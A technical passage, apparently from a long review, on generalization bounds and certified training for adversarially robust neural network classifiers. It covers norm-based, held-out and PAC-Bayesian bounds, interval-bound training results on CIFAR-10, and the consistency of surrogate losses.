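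A bound below 1 is therefore possible, but only with large margins. The absolute weights into each first-layer neuron add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. The term alone reaches 1 when γ is 0.21, so a useful guarantee would require worst-case margins, as computed by interval propagation, above a fifth of the largest possible score on much of the training set. With all ten digits, the factor 8K replaces 2, and the term rises to 8.2/γ.

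Typical norms are also far from 1. In a randomly initialized network with two hidden layers of 500 units, the absolute weights into a neuron above the first layer add up to about 25, so M is roughly 25², or about 640. The limits α_F and α_q are both about 32, and the term is about 4,100/γ. Using the largest row length instead of the Frobenius norm, as the proof allows, reduces the term to about 230/γ. Such a network's scores on MNIST images are typically around 0.5.

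Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a different norm-based bound on the error of trained networks without an attack. The bound was about 3 million for a convolutional network on MNIST and 3.8 × 10¹⁹ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They attribute its size partly to training with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the weight norms.

### Certifying fresh examples instead

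If 10,000 labelled examples played no part in training, a bound based on them doesn't need to cover a whole class of networks. Run any certificate on each example and count the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population certified error ≤ measured certified error + √(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of fresh examples. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(3.0/20,000), or 1.2 percentage points. The same limit applies to the robust error, and the formula contains no norms, width or depth.

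The 1.2 points cover sampling error but not the looseness of the certificate. The MNIST network of Raghunathan and colleagues had a certified error of 35% and an error of 16% under a PGD attack. If the 10,000 test images had no influence on training or tuning, the network's population robust error lies between 14.6% and 36.4% with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for only 2.8 points of that range. The other 19 points are the gap between the certified error and the PGD error, which a better certificate or attack would narrow.

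Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when error rates are low. If the certificate fails on 100 of 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's upper limit on the error rate is 2.2%. The exact binomial calculation, which finds the largest error rate at which there is still a 5% chance of 100 or fewer failures, gives 1.2%.

Fresh examples can also be used to calibrate a certificate. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority proves that no small Euclidean perturbation can change the vote. This method works for any network but is slow. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaced the proof with a fast test, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold, and used unlabelled held-out images to set the threshold.

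On ImageNet, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and perturbations of length up to 0.14, full smoothing used 2,000 network evaluations per image and certified 70% of images. The faster test used 51, including 50 for the vote, and approved 56%. Its guarantee is weaker, because an attack may flip the prediction on some approved inputs, though on average this happens on at most 5% of all inputs. In the simplest version, the threshold has to keep such errors below about 2.7% on noisy calibration images to guarantee 5% under attack. The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can allow an error rate above 5%.

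### What the uniform bounds still offer

A uniform bound is weaker when data are scarce, which is also when its not needing a held-out sample seems most valuable. With 100 labelled examples, holding out 20 leaves an uncertainty of 27 percentage points, while the tree-transform term at unit norms, using all 100, is about 5/γ.

The bound also covers every network in the class at once, so it still holds if a researcher trains thousands of networks, compares them on the training data and keeps any one of them. The guarantee from a held-out set covers only networks chosen without using that set, but correcting for such a choice adds only modest uncertainty. When a researcher chooses among 1,000 trained networks on the same 10,000 held-out examples, log(1,000/δ) replaces log(1/δ), and the uncertainty rises from 1.2 percentage points to 2.2.

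The strongest remaining argument for these bounds is that they relate robustness to properties of the weights, which a measured error rate cannot do. Yin and colleagues' ℓ1 suggestion came from their bounds. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes a regularizer for spectral norms that improved certified robustness in experiments. Such successes support the regularizer more than the theorem. A bound that is too large by a factor of a million can still rank networks correctly, but this is not guaranteed, and Bazinet and colleagues cite evidence that norm-based bounds sometimes fall as the actual generalization gap grows.

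### Bounds for randomized networks

The most successful way to get meaningful numbers from training data is to bound the average error of a randomized network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Choose a prior distribution P without using the sample. PAC-Bayesian theory then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q,

average risk ≤ average training risk + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

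The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with the same variance σ_w² for every weight, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_w². The layers' contributions are added rather than multiplied, so the divergence doesn't grow as rapidly as the norm products. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 contributes about 0.20 to the bound.

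Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, optimized a sharper form of this inequality on a two-class version of MNIST. For a network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 and the bound was 16.1%, compared with a test error of 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135%, so the bound distinguished learning from memorization. The problem is harder with ten classes, and in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), bounds for MNIST networks with three training objectives ranged from 33.5% to 42.5%. All these bounds are for error on unattacked inputs.

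PAC-Bayesian arguments can also apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights, as in the work of Farnia and colleagues, but the bounds then contain the product of spectral norms again. The 2023 paper with the VGG gaps gives a bound of this type for the exact robust loss. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks that classify graphs.

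### PAC-Bayesian bounds under attack

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, obtained small bounds by drawing a perturbation at random, from a distribution that may depend on the example, instead of taking the worst one in the ball. In their experiments, a weighted vote of decision trees separated the digits 1 and 7 under Euclidean attacks of length 1. They generated perturbations by attacking the prior's vote with PGD and adding a little uniform noise.

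For a vote trained against such perturbations, the bound was 6.5%, the measured error was 2.1%, and the error under an ordinary PGD attack was 2.8%. But like any bound on an attack loss, the 6.5% does not limit the robust error. Viallard and colleagues also consider an adversary who draws many perturbations and uses the most harmful, which is closer to the worst case but still below it. To bound the robust risk using their risk, one must add the total variation distance between the randomly attacked examples and the worst-case ones, which is very hard to estimate in practice.

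*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) uses a surrogate that bounds the worst-case loss from above. It applies randomized smoothing to a network with random weights. If the most common class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.64. The surrogate loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong or the radius is too small to cover the allowed perturbations, and 0 otherwise. This loss is never below the robust 0–1 error of the smoothed network, so a PAC-Bayesian bound on its expected value also bounds the population robust risk.

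The networks had 4.8 million weights on MNIST and 41 million on CIFAR-10. Both bounds were below 1 and only slightly above the certified error on held-out test images. These were the first such bounds for neural networks under attack. Mustafa and colleagues describe the earlier ones, including both founding results, as vacuous for modern networks. The guarantee applies to a smoothed, randomized network under Euclidean attacks, not to an ordinary network under ℓ∞ attacks. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

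The success on CIFAR-10 depended on fitting the prior to data; with a prior chosen without data, the trained network did no better than random guessing. Since the prior P must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, fitting it requires setting aside some of the training data. If training then barely moves Q away from P, the remaining examples act much like a held-out set. For example, on clean data, Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 60% or 70% of CIFAR-10's training set to obtain the prior, and the divergence after further training was only 1.62. The resulting bound was 14.0%, and the test error was 11.3%.

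*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) applies PAC-Bayesian theory to linear regression under adversarial attack, a much simpler model than a neural network. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may appear conservative.

### Verifying the training procedure

Another approach bounds the gap between test and training loss by limiting how much the trained network depends on any one example. If replacing a single training example can change the loss on any input by at most s, the expected gap is at most s. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) compute such limits by propagating intervals through the training steps. The final intervals contain every set of weights that could have resulted from replacing a given number of examples. They need limits for several replacements because the observed sample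 is only one of many possible samples. An inequality then extends the result to the distribution, with a multiplying factor of about 3.9 at 95% confidence for one natural setting.

Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous bounds, in settings from toy data to classification heads on large language models. They apply to the ordinary generalization gap, averaged over training sets. The definition of stability allows any loss, so a surrogate adversarial loss could in principle replace the ordinary one. The intervals would then have to cover changes to the input as well as the weights, which would loosen the bounds.

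### A second model as the surrogate

In *Bound to Disagree*, "surrogate" means a second, simpler model h that has a good generalization bound of its own. The target network f can err only where h errs or the two disagree, so

error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Disagreement doesn't depend on the correct label, so Bazinet and colleagues estimate it on unlabelled examples that neither model used in training. Their best bounds, which hold with 99% confidence, were 1.79% on MNIST, where the network's test error was 0.50%, and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, where it was 5.84%.

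Both came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. If the examples used to measure disagreement had labels, testing f on them directly would give a tighter bound. For example, an error of 5.84% on about 9,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gives an upper limit of 6.4% at the same confidence. The method is therefore useful mainly when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

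The paper's bounds apply to clean inputs and do not cover adversarial risk, because two networks can agree on every clean image and still classify an attacked image differently. The inequality has a robust version, in which both errors become robust errors and the last term becomes the probability that f and h disagree somewhere in the ε-ball. Bounding that term would require a certificate that compares the two networks throughout the ball, and the simpler model would also need its own robust guarantee.

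## What happens when a network is trained to minimize a surrogate?

Adversarial training can leave the surrogate loss high, which weakens both of the original bounds. Certified training minimizes the surrogate directly. Raghunathan and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using their semidefinite bound. Most later methods for deeper networks use interval bound propagation, which computes the same limits as the tree transform.

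### Training with interval bounds

One training step has four parts:

1. Put an interval of ±ε around every pixel of a training image and propagate the intervals to the last hidden layer.
2. For each wrong class, compute a lower limit on the correct class's lead over it.
3. Compute the cross-entropy as if these lower limits were the actual leads.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent on this loss.

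The network with two hidden layers from the section on the tree transform has a lead of 3.0 at the clean input. The lower limit on its lead is 1.4 at ε = 0.1 and −0.2 at ε = 0.2. The cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is 0.05 without an attack, 0.22 at ε = 0.1 and 0.80 at ε = 0.2. Gradient descent can lower this loss by raising the clean lead or by narrowing the intervals. Shrinking weights narrows the intervals, and so does switching units off, because an inactive unit passes on no uncertainty. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that certified networks have sparser activations.

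Training at the full ε from the start works badly because the intervals become so wide that their limits carry almost no information about the image. In a randomly initialized network with 500 units per layer, the absolute weights into a neuron sum to about 25. The ReLU halves the widths on average, so each layer makes the intervals about 12.6 times wider, and three layers make them about 2,000 times wider.

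Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from 0. They also shifted from the clean loss to the interval loss by minimizing κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss) while κ fell from 1 to 0. Their schedule took hundreds of epochs. Later methods shortened it with smaller initial weights, batch normalization and extra regularization. Some also dropped the κ schedule, which was a mistake according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. In its experiments, interval training did better when the clean loss kept more weight than earlier work had given it.

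### Applying the risk bound

For two classes, the interval loss equals ℓ(Tf(x, y), y), so training lowers the empirical term in Khim and Loh's bound. The theorem applies only to losses between 0 and 1, so a researcher could train with the cross-entropy and then evaluate the bound with the ramp loss.

Training doesn't directly lower the complexity term. That term contains M, the product of the limits on the absolute weights into a neuron. M includes every weight, whether or not its unit is active. The interval loss depends only on the interval widths around the training images, and inactive units add nothing to those widths. A network can therefore have narrow intervals around every training image and still have a large M.

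Many of the best current methods mix the interval loss with an attack loss, so they don't minimize an upper bound on the robust loss. MTL-IBP minimizes α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss). SABR uses PGD to find an attacked input and propagates a small box around it that covers only part of the ε-ball. The one-input network in the first section had an attack loss of 0.3, a robust loss of 0.6 and a surrogate loss of 0.9. With α = 0.1 the mixed loss is 0.36, which is below the robust loss, so a low mixed loss doesn't by itself guarantee a low robust loss. Khim and Loh's bound still applies to the trained network, but its empirical term must be computed with the full interval loss.

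*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced a mixture called AD-CERT. Its attack part compares the network's prediction at an attacked image with the prediction of an adversarially trained teacher at the clean image. On TinyImageNet, lowering the weight of the interval loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised accuracy on clean and attacked images, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

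*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual practice of training with loose interval bounds, then verifying with tighter bounds and branch and bound. The choice of verifier matters most when ε is small. On CIFAR-10, one MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 of 51.4% with linear bound propagation and 63.2% with branch and bound. For the corresponding network at ε = 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

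### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The rows for AD-CERT, SortNet and the teachers come from Melis and colleagues. The rows for SABR and pure interval training come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which retuned older methods.

| ε | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
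| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 82.0 | n/a | 64.1 |
| 2/255 | Interval training | 69.2 | n/a | 56.0 |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 56.1 | n/a | 34.3 |
| 8/255 | Interval training | 51.0 | n/a | 35.4 |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | n/a | 40.4 |

Certified training leaves little uncertainty about a network's robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy of AD-CERT at 8/255 lies between 35.8% and 36.7% on these test images. For the teachers, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

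But the networks lose actual robustness in exchange. At 8/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 42.0% of images and AD-CERT on only 36.7%. Unless AutoAttack missed successful attacks on more than 5% of images, the teacher is more robust, and it is also 20 points more accurate on clean images. The same tradeoff appears at 2/255, where Melis and colleagues trained a network to match the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions. Its accuracy under attack was 1.6 points higher than AD-CERT's, but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower.

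SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255. Its architecture ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so no attack succeeds if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. The guarantee therefore subtracts a fixed penalty from the clean margin, as the surrogate of Yin and colleagues does, but the architecture keeps the penalty small. SortNet does much worse relative to other methods at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.9%.

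Among ordinary ReLU networks, progress at 8/255 has been slow. Interval training, which dates from 2018, comes within half a point of AD-CERT when carefully tuned. That gap is about as large as the variation between random seeds, which had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points in the retuning study. *CTBENCH* also found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably under fair tuning. At 2/255, however, the newer methods are better by eight or nine points.

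These experiments measured certified accuracy on the test images, so they don't show the gap between training and test certified error. They do show that test accuracy can overstate how well a network does on new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test set. When the retuning study tuned on 20% of the training images instead, the results were worse in every comparison at 2/255 and in almost every one at 8/255. If the networks didn't train on those images, the smaller training set explains part of the drop. Each test-set search covered 300 configurations. The previous section's correction for choosing among 300 networks is 2.1 points, but it assumes a list fixed in advance, and here an optimizer used earlier test results to pick later configurations.

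Networks trained with interval bounds at 8/255 classify only 51% of clean test images correctly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) attributes the low accuracy of interval methods to severe regularization that limits what the network can fit. If so, the surrogate loss is already high on the training set, and the gap is probably not the main problem for these networks.

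### Why tighter bounds can train worse

A tighter relaxation ought to be a better training objective. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* with five relaxations, using each for both training and certification. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, on an MNIST network trained in the standard way. The last two columns show certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

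| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

CROWN is the linear bound propagation described earlier, and DeepZ encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. hBox uses intervals only for units that can switch on or off, and tracks all other units exactly.

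hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network. Certifying the interval-trained MNIST network with hBox would therefore give at least 86.8%. Better weights existed, and training with hBox didn't find them. Jovanović and colleagues turn this into a theorem: with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. They propose two reasons why real optimizers fail.

One problem is that a surrogate can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For example, take the output ρ(x + w) + 1, where ρ is the ReLU, w is a weight and the input x ranges from −1 to 1. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either 0 or the line x + w, depending on which end of the unit's input range is further from zero. For w just below 0 it uses 0, and the bound on the output is 1. For w just above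 0 it uses the line, and the bound drops to almost 0. Gradient descent can't detect this jump from the slopes on either side. A large network can have such a jump wherever a unit's input range becomes symmetric about zero.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slopes of the bounding lines depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima.

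To isolate the effect of discontinuity, Jovanović and colleagues artificially widened the intervals before each ReLU by amounts that jump as the intervals' limits change. They varied the frequency of the jumps while keeping the overall looseness about the same. With a maximum widening of 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81.8% at the lowest frequency, 79.0% at 300 times that frequency and 57.0% at 1,000 times. Discontinuity alone can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy, although it took very frequent jumps to do so. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one fault often introduced another, and no repaired version performed better than intervals.

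Balauca and colleagues smooth the objective instead of changing the relaxation, by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and minimizing the average loss. In the one-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 replaces the jump at w = 0 with a gradual slope that passes through 0.54. In one comparison, smoothing raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training from 90.0% to 91.9%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary interval training. The noise level has to be chosen carefully because, on a small convolutional network, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

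The full CROWN-IBP training method combines CROWN-based and interval losses, with weights that change as ε increases. After retuning, it reached 60.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, about five percentage points above pure interval training. At ε = 8/255, the best certified results required reducing the weight on the CROWN-based loss almost to zero by the end of training.

### Does the lowest surrogate risk give the lowest robust error?

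Certified training replaces the 0–1 error as well as the maximum over the ball. If we could compute the maximum exactly and had unlimited data, would minimizing the average worst-case cross-entropy also minimize the robust 0–1 error? Statisticians call a loss consistent if minimizing its average with unlimited data also minimizes the error it replaces. Without an adversary, the cross-entropy and the hinge loss are both consistent.

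With an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) recounts a counterexample in which two equally common classes are both uniform on the same ball of radius ε around 0. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of 1/2. Another classifier, f, is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. Every example is within ε of the centre and also within ε of points where f is positive, so the adversary can make f wrong on every example, giving it a robust error of 1.

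Yet f almost minimizes the surrogate risk. If φ is the loss as a function of the margin, the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n) at every example, which tends to φ(0) as n grows. No function can do better than φ(0) here, because the labels are coin flips and the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0) for a convex loss.

The exact criterion, for continuous losses that never increase with the margin and tend to 0, is that some a must satisfy

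½ · [φ(a) + φ(−a)] < φ(0).

The ramp loss used in the founding papers meets the condition, because a = γ gives 1/2 on the left and φ(0) is 1 on the right. It is therefore consistent, whereas the cross-entropy used in training is not. The sigmoid loss fails because both sides equal 1/2, but it meets the condition if it is shifted to the right.

The counterexample is unusual, and a convex loss can be consistent for a particular distribution. If the data have a density, Frank's condition for this is that, under some optimal attack, there is zero probability that an attacked input is equally likely to belong to either class. The counterexample fails this condition because its classes are equally likely everywhere.

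Frank also bounds how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum. For consistent losses,

robust error − lowest robust error ≤ c · (robust surrogate risk − lowest robust surrogate risk),

where c = 2 for the ramp loss. The cross-entropy has a bound of this form if, under an optimal attack, the label probabilities stay away from 1/2. If one class always has a probability of at least 90%, for example, c is about 2.7. A more general bound covers every distribution for which the loss is consistent, but it depends on the distribution. Frank leaves open whether these bounds are the best possible.

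The results above assume that training can choose any function. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies restricted classes H, such as linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer. An H-consistency bound limits the gap between a function's error and the lowest error in H, given the gap between its surrogate risk and the lowest surrogate risk in H. Zhong proves that worst-case convex losses and the worst-case sigmoid loss have no useful bound of this kind, under mild assumptions that hold for most classes used in practice. The ramp loss does have such bounds.

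### What carries over to upper-bound surrogates

Convex losses also fail for networks trained with interval bounds or a semidefinite penalty. In the counterexample, a network can be positive on the ball except for a narrow dip below zero at the centre. Multiplying its output by 1/n shrinks the bounds and the penalty by the same factor, so as n grows the surrogate cross-entropy tends to φ(0), its lowest possible value, while the robust error stays at 1.

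Frank's positive results apply only in part to upper-bound surrogates. Such a surrogate is never below the robust ramp loss, so its risk can replace the robust surrogate risk in the inequality above. However, the right-hand side then can't fall below c times the difference between the lowest surrogate risk and the lowest robust ramp risk. If every network in the class has substantial slack, minimizing the surrogate may select a network whose robust error is far above the lowest.

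Interval bounds can avoid this slack in principle. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that interval-certified networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof gives no useful limit on the size of the network. It also doesn't show that training can find the right weights, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that training usually doesn't find them.

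When the surrogate is the worst-case cross-entropy, a network's robust error is still at most the average surrogate loss divided by ln 2 (about 0.69), because the loss is at least ln 2 wherever an attack succeeds. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a robust error of at most 14.4%. At an average of 0.7, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

### Reflecting the loss in the attack

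In 2023, Mianjy and Arora pointed out in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that the attack in adversarial training maximizes the cross-entropy, an upper bound on the 0–1 error, and that a large upper bound doesn't prove that the network errs. They proposed that the attack maximize a lower bound on the error instead. The cross-entropy at margin z is ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), and their lower bound is its reflection about the origin, −ℓ(−z) = −ln(1 + e^z). The network still trains on the cross-entropy at the attacked input.

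With two classes, the cross-entropy and the reflected loss both fall as the margin rises, so an exact attack would choose the same input for either. The reflection changes only the size of the gradient. At a margin of 5, the slope of the cross-entropy is −0.007 and that of the reflected loss is −0.993, so plain gradient steps on the reflected loss are much longer for examples that the network classifies confidently. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient doesn't change. In experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on test performance.

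The reflection mainly helps prove that both the attack and the training converge. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. The theorem assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin larger than the attack size ν, measured in Euclidean length. It allows any network width, unlike the earlier convergence result of Gao and colleagues. Each training step uses a fresh example, so the guarantee applies directly to new data.

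However, the theorem covers an attack only if it pushes the score, normalized by the size of the hidden weights, past zero to the wrong side by more than a threshold β. With m hidden units and output weights of ±κ, β must be at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m. Moving an input by ν changes the normalized score by at most νκ√m. If α is 1/2 or less, no attack on a correctly classified example can exceed the threshold, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond low ordinary error. Mianjy and Arora note that a smaller κ allows a smaller β, but reducing κ also shrinks the scores by the same factor. The theorem covers every successful attack only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

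The reflection doesn't apply to pure interval training, because that method computes a lower bound on the margin without searching for an attack. A mixed objective such as MTL-IBP could use the reflection in its PGD part.
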